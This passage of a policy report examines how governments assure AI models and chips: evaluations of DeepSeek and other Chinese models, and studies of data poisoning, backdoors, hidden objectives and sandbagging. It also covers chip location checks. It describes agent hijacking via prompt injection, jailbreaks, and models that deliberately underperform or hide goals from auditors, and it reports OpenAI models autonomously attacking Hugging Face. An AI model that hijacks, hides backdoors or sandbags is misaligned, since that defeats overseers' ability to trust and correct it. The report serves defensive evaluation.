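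Small organisations could share an outside laboratory, which might test a common base model once. Each buyer would still have to test the model for its own use, because a 70 percent success rate on handwriting matters only to an office that receives handwritten documents. The government should choose and pay the laboratory, since a tester who depends on the supplier for work has a reason to be lenient. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes and tries out a method for such outside reviews. It finds that weak incentives and limited resources also hold them back, and suggests starting the review early in development, when it costs less.

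### Cards that go out of date

A card describes one version of a system. The NOVA pack is dated March 2026 and gives March 2027 as its next review, and a supplier could replace an underlying model several times before then. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists the assumption that evidence stays up to date among the testing assumptions that may not hold for AI agents.

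JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update, and the CETaS card would need revising at the same time. If an office has ten tools, each updated four times a year, and each update takes five days to review, the reviews take 200 working days, almost a full year's work for one person. The office can save time by rerunning the 5,000 test documents automatically and having a person examine only those whose ranking changed. As with the drone trials, it should also add new test cases regularly.

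Renewal at each update would still miss drift between updates, for example if the people whose documents the tool reads start using new slang. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this requirement has not yet led to concrete contract terms.

To monitor the document tool, analysts would read a random sample of the documents it did not flag. At the loose setting, 1,000 unflagged documents would contain about 4 important ones. If the new slang cut the tool's recall from 90 to 70 percent, they would contain about 13. A sample of 100 would be too small to reveal the change, because it would usually contain none or one in either case. Reading 1,000 documents at a minute each takes about 17 hours. The contract should let the agency suspend the tool or return to an earlier version if the sample contains too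 many important documents.

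## Checking a model of foreign or unknown origin: DeepSeek and poisoned training data

A system card works only if the supplier fills it in, and a company in a rival state may have no reason to do so. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose parent is the hedge fund High Flyer, is not accountable to American officials. But it publishes the weights of its models, so a government can download and test them without the company's help.

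### What the American testers measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, runs the US government's tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first results, from September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), including some private ones because a developer can train a model on a public test.

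The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. One US model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, performed at a similar level to DeepSeek and cost 35 percent less on average.

For an agency that wants to use AI agents, the most serious result was about hijacking. This is a form of prompt injection in which an email or other text leads an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. In CAISI's simulations, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. A buyer can't tell from this ratio how often to expect a hijack,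 since it could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent.

CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the requests and the US models with 8 percent. Such a high rate is bad for the public, because criminals can use the model too. It is less clearly a defect for an armed force, which may want a model that rarely refuses, as the US military did when it asked OpenAI for one.

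In the last comparison, which was political, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low, however. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives V3.1's rate as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models.

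### How quickly the results changed

CAISI has since evaluated four more Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Model and developer | Date of results | Subjects tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | December 2025 | Capability, political slant | Behind leading US models, and heavily censored in Chinese |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | May 2026 | Capability, cost | About 8 months behind the US frontier, but cheap |
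| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Resisted every public hijacking attack, with mixed safeguards |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | Cyber capability | Well behind the best US models, with few refusals |

The conclusion about price no longer held by spring 2026, when DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to CAISI (2026).

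GLM-5.2 is evidence that not all Chinese models are easy to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that 31 publicly available attacks, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents, all failed. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break in.

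Kimi K3 did not refuse such work either. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results provide little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded one.

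CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An intelligence agency that tested the model in English and then used it on Chinese documents would badly underestimate its slant. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since testing V3.1, so the two models' figures cannot be compared.

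CAISI is not a neutral party. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to its first evaluation by claiming that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has its own political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap between the United States and China, while CAISI shows a widening one. In CAISI's favour, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4's results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about six months more advanced than it did on CAISI's. Because V4's weights are public, other laboratories can repeat CAISI's public tests, though not its private ones.

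Speed is also a problem. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the first results on Kimi K3 took a week. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report *Red Lines* published on Huxiu. Three days may be enough to run automatic tests for jailbreaks and hijacking, but it is very little time to look for something a developer has hidden.

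### Four worries about a Chinese model

Objections to DeepSeek often combine four separate worries, and moving the model onto the buyer's own machines deals with only one of them.

| Worry | Through DeepSeek's app or website | Weights on the buyer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Yes | No, if the machines have no outside connection |
| Safeguards are weak | Yes | Yes, though the buyer can add its own |
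| Output is biased | Yes | Yes, though retraining may reduce it |
| The developer sabotages the model | Possible at any time | Possible only before the download |

The first worry is that DeepSeek's service sends users' data to China. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleges that Americans' data goes there through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company. A weights file cannot send data by itself, because it is only a list of numbers. The software that runs it might, and so might an agent with internet access, so the buyer needs to run the model on its own machines and keep them off the internet.

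Running a model on an agency's own servers does not fix weak safeguards. CAISI found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2 by testing downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warns that results through a developer's online service may differ. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An agency can compensate by screening requests with separate software and by limiting what an agent may open or send, since limits on the agent still work if someone hijacks it.

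Ticong reports that DeepSeek's political slant also persists when people run the model locally. Perplexity, an American search company, tried to train the slant out of R1 in early 2025 and published the result under a new name. Such retraining can only target a bias that somebody has noticed. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* examined DeepSeek's advice on foreign-policy crises, where a leaning towards escalation could matter more than a Party slogan and would not show up in a search for slogans. It recommended that security organisations keep testing models with their own scenarios.

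Bias can also look like sabotage. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of cases under ordinary instructions. The rate rose to about 27 percent when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. A ministry using the code would have the same problem either way, but the cause matters for prevention, because broad testing may reveal an accidental fault, whereas a saboteur would try to hide a deliberate one.

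Running the weights locally limits what a saboteur can do. DeepSeek could change the model behind its website at any time or give one customer a different version, but it cannot alter a file that an agency has already downloaded. It would have had to plant any defect in advance, without knowing who would use the model. On a disconnected machine, a backdoor could not send out secrets, but it could still produce a wrong threat rating.

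### The American ban and others

Congress acted without waiting for a conclusive test. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence*, gave the department 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices, and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. According to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the ban mainly targets DeepSeek and High Flyer, but also extends to successor models, companies with a 20 percent ownership link and subcontractors.

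Published summaries disagree about how far the ban extends beyond DeepSeek. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on all AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* gives a similar account. But the act has a separate paragraph headed "Consideration of guidance", which suggests that removal is compulsory for DeepSeek but the department has more discretion over other companies. On that reading, the ban would not automatically cover GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, although both came out after DeepSeek V4 and did better on cyber tasks.

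The secretary of defense can grant waivers case by case. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists research, national security analysis and mission-critical functions as the permitted grounds. The exception for research is necessary because researchers have to run a model to look for a backdoor in it. The exception for mission-critical functions makes less sense, since a backdoor would do the most harm there.

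Other governments imposed different restrictions. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek's products and services from government systems the next month, and several South Korean ministries blocked access to the service. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from the state administration in July 2025, but the national cyber agency's warning made an exception for open models that an organisation can inspect and run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. That exception addresses the worry about data but leaves whoever installs the model to deal with the other three worries.

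Critics of such bans argue that a model's origin is a poor substitute for testing it. GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 are both Chinese, but they are not equally easy to hijack. Origin can also be hard to define. DeepSeek made small versions of R1 by further training Meta's Llama, an American model, and The Decoder notes that the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, built its own model on a Chinese one. People can also adapt and rename Chinese models without disclosing where they came from, so a ban that relies on names will miss these versions. The House Homeland Security Committee, which supports a tougher policy, found that this makes much of the use of Chinese models in American companies hard to track.

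Part of the case against DeepSeek has no bearing on whether its models are safe to use. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek and five other developers of training their models on answers extracted from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in breach of the American companies' terms. If true, this may justify sanctions, but training on another model's answers does not in itself create a backdoor.

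The better defence of a ban is that tests cannot show for certain whether a model has been sabotaged. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a US armed force would be an obvious target. If an American model does the same job, the department loses little by excluding DeepSeek, so a ban is reasonable even if the chance of sabotage is small. The argument is weaker where the buyer cannot get a comparable model at an affordable price, and it does not show that an American model is free of sabotage. A ban is a sensible first step for operational systems, provided the remaining models are still tested, for example through the common assessment that the same act requires. According to NIST, CAISI has also agreed with the General Services Administration to evaluate models when civilian agencies buy them.

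### How few documents can plant a defect

A government that excludes Chinese developers could still field a model that Chinese saboteurs have poisoned, because every large developer trains on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

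Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These were intended to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of its training data.

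The share made almost no difference. With 100 documents the backdoor did not form reliably, but 250 were enough at every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were about 0.00016 percent of the training text. An inspector would struggle to find them by reading samples. If all the training text came in documents of similar length, there would be some 155 million of them, and the chance that a random sample of 10,000 included even one of the poisoned ones would be

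10,000 × 250 / 155,000,000 ≈ 1.6 percent

Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for today's leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion weights. Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. A backdoor that made a model underrate threats from one country but stay accurate about all others might take many more documents or fail altogether. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. The study did not establish whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There is some reason for concern, because in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in finished models, and ordinary safety training failed to remove them.

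### Searching for a backdoor

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor by chance. If the trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a laboratory trying 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to test them all. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would expose, however cleverly chosen. For some simple kinds of network, even a person with the weights could not find it. The proof rules out a general guarantee that testing will find a backdoor, though it does not show that anyone has planted one like this in a large language model.

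In practice, backdoors often leave traces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a scanner that uses two of these traces in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and can sometimes be made to repeat those examples. A model's internal activity and output also change in a recognisable way when the trigger is present. The scanner collects fragments of memorised text and checks which ones produce that change, so it needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

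The researchers tested the method on 41 models that they had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and it found the backdoor in 36 (88 percent). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent. It also recovered triggers in most of a handful of models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. Microsoft warns that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that subtly changes a model's judgment would be harder to detect. None of the models tested had more than 14 billion weights.

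The value of a clean scan depends on how closely a real saboteur's work resembles these examples. Suppose an agency thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88 percent of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent. If it catches only 10 percent of the backdoors a state would plant, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. The second case is quite possible, because the scanner is public and a saboteur can adjust a backdoor until it passes.

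In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A test of one model can't establish a detection rate, but the result supports a contract term that gives inspectors access to the weights and training data.

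*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, reports a less encouraging experiment from the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify those models. Questioning failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training on a correct example brought out their hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had underperformed deliberately.

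In all these experiments, researchers had planted the defects, so they knew how many there were. Nobody knows how many backdoors exist in models on sale, or whether any government has planted one. A search that finds nothing in DeepSeek should lower an agency's suspicion somewhat. It should lower it more if the searchers had the training data, but DeepSeek has not published that data.

### What a record of origin adds

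When inspecting a model is inconclusive, a buyer can look at its history. The simplest record is a digital signature. The developer signs the fingerprint of the weights file with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature with the developer's public key. The signature also shows who released the file, which a fingerprint alone does not. The Open Source Security Foundation published a standard tool for signing models in April 2025. But a valid DeepSeek signature proves only that a file came from DeepSeek, which does not help a buyer who distrusts DeepSeek.

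Signatures are more useful against tampering with a file on its way to the buyer. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai weights from Hugging Face, the main public store of models, as many companies do. In July 2026, models from OpenAI autonomously attacked Hugging Face, which stopped them with some difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An intruder who replaced a popular file there could reach thousands of buyers, but a signature would expose the replacement as long as the developer kept its signing key elsewhere.

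An AI bill of materials covers more of a model's history. If a Texas company filled one out honestly, the department would learn from it that the company's coding assistant began as a DeepSeek model. A buyer can partly check such a claim. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of more than 600 small models to identify which were derived from others. Their method found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its identifications were right. It requires only the ability to query both models, so an agency could use it on a supplier's closed product. However, the models tested had at most 4 billion weights, and a supplier who wanted to hide a model's origin might retrain it until the resemblance faded.

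Neither record is detailed enough to identify the 250 poisoned documents. A bill of materials might list "public web text, collected in March", which would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone find them. If a poisoned page came to light later, though, a developer with good records could work out which models were trained on it, and a buyer with a bill of materials would know whether it was using one of them. Even a perfect record for the weights does not rule out tampering with the chips that run them.

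Each update needs the same checks as the original model. An agency that runs its own copy can keep the approved version in service while it installs the new one on separate machines, verifies its signature, and repeats the tests for hijacking and bias. After switching, it should keep the old version in case the new one fails. This is slower than accepting a supplier's updates automatically, and it conflicts with the department's target of deploying new models within 30 days. Updates may also stop. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese models while Washington prepared to act against some of their developers. A downloaded model would keep working without updates, but the agency would have to fix any newly discovered weakness itself.

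The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) combines many of these measures and warns buyers about poisoned datasets and compromised hardware and commercial products. Before a model goes into use, its security assessment should include a software bill of materials, integrity checks on the software and the model, and reviews of the code and supply chain. Teams should also document the origin and reliability of the data. The assessment then becomes part of the file for the whole system, which an official uses to decide whether to grant authority to operate. If a scan finds a serious weakness that nobody can fix, the official must either refuse authorisation or justify the risk in writing.

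Much of this is optional. The guide offers advice on existing policy, lets each part of the department choose its own tolerance for risk, and does not apply to systems already in operation. Its scans look mainly for known software flaws. Because a backdoor can sit in the model's weights rather than in code, a poisoned model could pass every scan and have a complete bill of materials and a valid signature. The guide does call for testing under realistic attack. To make that testing useful against a hidden backdoor, the department could have people who did not train the model search its weights, and have the authorising official record what those people were allowed to see.

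## Trust in chips and data centres: the dispute over Nvidia's H20

A government that has checked a model's weights and software still has to run them on chips that somebody else designed and made. Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia sells most of the advanced ones. China must decide whether to trust a rival's chips, much as the United States must decide whether to trust DeepSeek's models. Chips are harder to check, because a laboratory can copy a weights file and test it freely but has to cut a chip open to see its circuits.

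### The summons and the denial

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions (Caixin, *CX Briefing*, 2025). The restrictions limited computing power, so the H20 had roughly a seventh of the raw speed of the H100, a leading Nvidia chip at the time. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume in July.

About two weeks later, on July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and hand over documents, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features. It also claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, TRT World reported. Neither point shows that the H20 contained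 such technology, and the regulator's announcement cited no test of the chip. The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

Nvidia denied the claim the same evening and followed with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers". It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a spare key and that researchers found to have serious flaws. It also distinguished a hardwired control from optional software that customers install, such as a phone's "find my phone" function. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese and addressed it to American policymakers as well, according to *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware).

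Nvidia's denial proves little, because the company would have had reason to issue it whether or not it was true. Chinese officials also had some grounds for suspicion. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it. The documents were evidence of what an American agency might do, but they did not show that anything was wrong with the H20.

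Beijing acted against Nvidia without proof that its chips were insecure. Chinese authorities reportedly steered state bodies away from the company's products, and the H20 brought in only about $50 million in Nvidia's third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*.

### Location checks become a condition of sale

The American proposals that worried Beijing were a response to smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how shell companies in countries such as Malaysia import GPUs legally, relabel them and ship them to China. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. The White House endorsed the idea in July, before the summons.

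The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Exporters could meet it with on-site audits, sworn statements from companies or electronic location checks. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which, unlike surprise ones, would give a smuggler time to move chips around.

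That month the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

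Washington had meanwhile begun to allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Each H200 had to pass through the United States for inspection, where an independent laboratory tested its performance and security. This reassured the exporter, but it also gave Americans access to every chip before delivery, which may worry buyers who remember the Snowden documents. Beijing restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. It gave no reason, though both the H20 and the H200 could still be licensed, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

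At the end of November Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In 2025 the company had defended such software as optional and under the customer's control, but that defence is weaker now that some customers must use it.

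In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That day, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

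The Commerce Department sees a chip that can verify its location as a safeguard against smuggling, while a Chinese ministry sees a machine in its own data centre that responds to a foreign server. This fear is not unique to China, since the Pentagon would be unlikely to install a Chinese chip that reported its position to Shenzhen, even if it did nothing more than that.

### Measuring distance by delay

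The electronic check relies on no signal travelling faster than light. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the round-trip time. Because the number is new each time, a recorded reply would fail the check.

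Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go both ways, the chip's greatest possible distance is

distance ≤ 300 km per ms × round-trip time / 2

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in the city gets a reply from it in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds.

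A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres. That range includes much of China, but the chip may be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove the part due to distance, so the check can confirm that a chip is where it should be but cannot prove that it has been smuggled. A slow or missing reply is only a reason to send an inspector.

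A landmark also has to be close to the chip. A reply proves that the chip is within 100 kilometres only if it arrives in under 0.67 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to produce its signature. This matters for data centres near the Chinese border.

Using the speed of light as the limit gives a larger circle than assuming ordinary internet speeds, but a smuggler cannot defeat it with a private cable. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight, so a verifier who assumed ordinary speeds might conclude that a 20-millisecond reply came from within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler in Hainan with a direct private cable to Kuala Lumpur could reply in about 19 milliseconds and pass. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns about such cables.

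Even that limit holds only if the landmark is reliable and the key stays on the chip. If an intruder controls the landmark, its timings are worthless. Its registered location may also be wrong. In an experiment described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), 169 measuring points around the world timed their connection to a cloud server, and one reported a time too short to be possible from its registered location. Someone who extracted the key from a smuggled chip could put it in a device in Kuala Lumpur, which would then respond in the chip's place. An expert told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and hard to remove without highly specialised tools. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its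 hardware instead, but they have tried this only on a small scale.

The location check works only while a chip is switched on and connected, so it misses chips in a warehouse or on a ship, where many of them disappear. It also does not identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the GPU will pass every check. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on such remote access in November 2026.

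The estimated costs are too low to be a serious objection. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the export control agency $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra staff. Reliability at scale is less certain. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the methods are easy to fool and untested on large numbers of chips.

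Human inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working dummies with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers attached. An inspector who switched on each machine and had it sign a random number would have caught this, so the two methods work better in combination.

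### From a location check to an off-switch

A location check verifies where a chip is without stopping it. A remote off-switch stops the chip on command. A third design would stop the chip unless it regularly received permission to continue. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose something like this third design in 2027, requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. The owner could not get around this by disconnecting the chip from the network, because the chip would not work without a valid licence.

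The Chip Security Act would provide only for locating chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still add one.

The buyer's difficulty is that the functions each need a secret key in the chip, built-in software (firmware) to process messages, and a connection to the outside. A supplier that can add a location check with a firmware update may be able to add an off-switch the same way. Some American researchers have openly discussed adding one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that favours location checks, suggests that regulators might later lock chips that turn up in restricted places. A promise about the current firmware therefore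 cannot settle Beijing's worry about later updates.

An armed force can protect itself from both functions by keeping its chips on an isolated network and refusing unexamined updates. The chips then cannot respond to a landmark server, so the exporter would have to rely on inspections instead, and a military buyer may not want to admit foreign inspectors. Isolation also does not protect against a defect already in the chip that needs no outside command to take effect.

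### Where someone could alter a chip

A designer, factory, software supplier or shipper could each make a malicious change, and no single inspection covers all of them.

| Stage | Possible change | What may reveal it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Extra circuits in the plans, perhaps in a part licensed from another company | Reviewing and simulating the design files | Buyers of commercial chips rarely get the files |
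| Manufacture | The factory adds or alters circuits | Imaging a chip layer by layer and comparing it with the design | It destroys the chip and requires the design |
| Firmware | Someone alters the built-in software before delivery or in an update | Checking signatures and examining the code | A signature cannot expose a change by the signer |
| Delivery | Someone swaps or adds parts | Seals, X-rays and comparison with a known good machine | It can miss changes inside a chip |

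Running the chip and checking its answers will find ordinary faults, but it is unlikely to expose a hidden circuit that waits for a trigger, just as testing a model is unlikely to expose a backdoor. Imaging is more promising. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues photographed the insides of four chips, compared the pictures with design files in which they had planted 40 differences, and found 37 of them. But the most advanced of these chips was made with technology about a decade older than the H20's, with much larger circuits. The method also requires a trustworthy design file for comparison, so it would miss a change made by the designer.

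The number of chips a laboratory needs to examine depends on where the tampering happens. A change to the master pattern affects every chip the factory makes from it, so examining one may be enough. If someone swaps 1 chip in 100 during delivery, a laboratory that cuts open 50 chips has only a 39 percent chance of including a swapped one.

Firmware is the easiest layer for a buyer to check, because signatures and fingerprints work on it as they do on model weights. A buyer should also make sure nobody can reinstall an old version with a known flaw. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is probably not secure enough.

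### The American attempt at trusted manufacture

The United States had trouble trusting the chips in its own weapons long before the dispute over the H20. In 2004 the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency began paying IBM for guaranteed access to its American chip factories, under what became the Trusted Foundry programme. The government later accredited other companies, including chip designers and packagers, whose staff and premises met its security rules. It vetted the people who made the chips so that it would not have to inspect every chip.

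The programme always covered a small share of the department's chips, about 2 percent of the roughly 2 billion it acquires each year, according to published estimates. It was mainly for custom chips in sensitive military systems. Almost all the others are ordinary commercial products, including the GPUs that run the department's language models.

The programme also depended on companies with other priorities. IBM left chip manufacturing in 2015 and handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced chips in 2018 because too few customers would have paid for them. The programme still had a vetted factory, but it could not make the kind of chip that AI needs. The department has continued to pay for access, and in 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. In 2024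 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence.

Since about 2020 the department has moved towards treating every factory as potentially hostile and collecting evidence about the chip itself. Engineers check the design at several points, protect the files they send to the factory, and test or image samples of the finished chips. This lets the department use the best commercial factories, but it works best for chips the department designs. To check a GPU bought from Nvidia, the department would need Nvidia's design files, and there is no agreed measure of how much evidence is enough.

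### Chips that never arrive and data centres that burn

Chips can be unavailable even if no one has tampered with them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A Chinese blockade or a severe earthquake could therefore cut off the US military's supply along with everyone else's. TSMC has begun producing advanced chips in Arizona, but when it made its first Nvidia Blackwell wafer there in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory.

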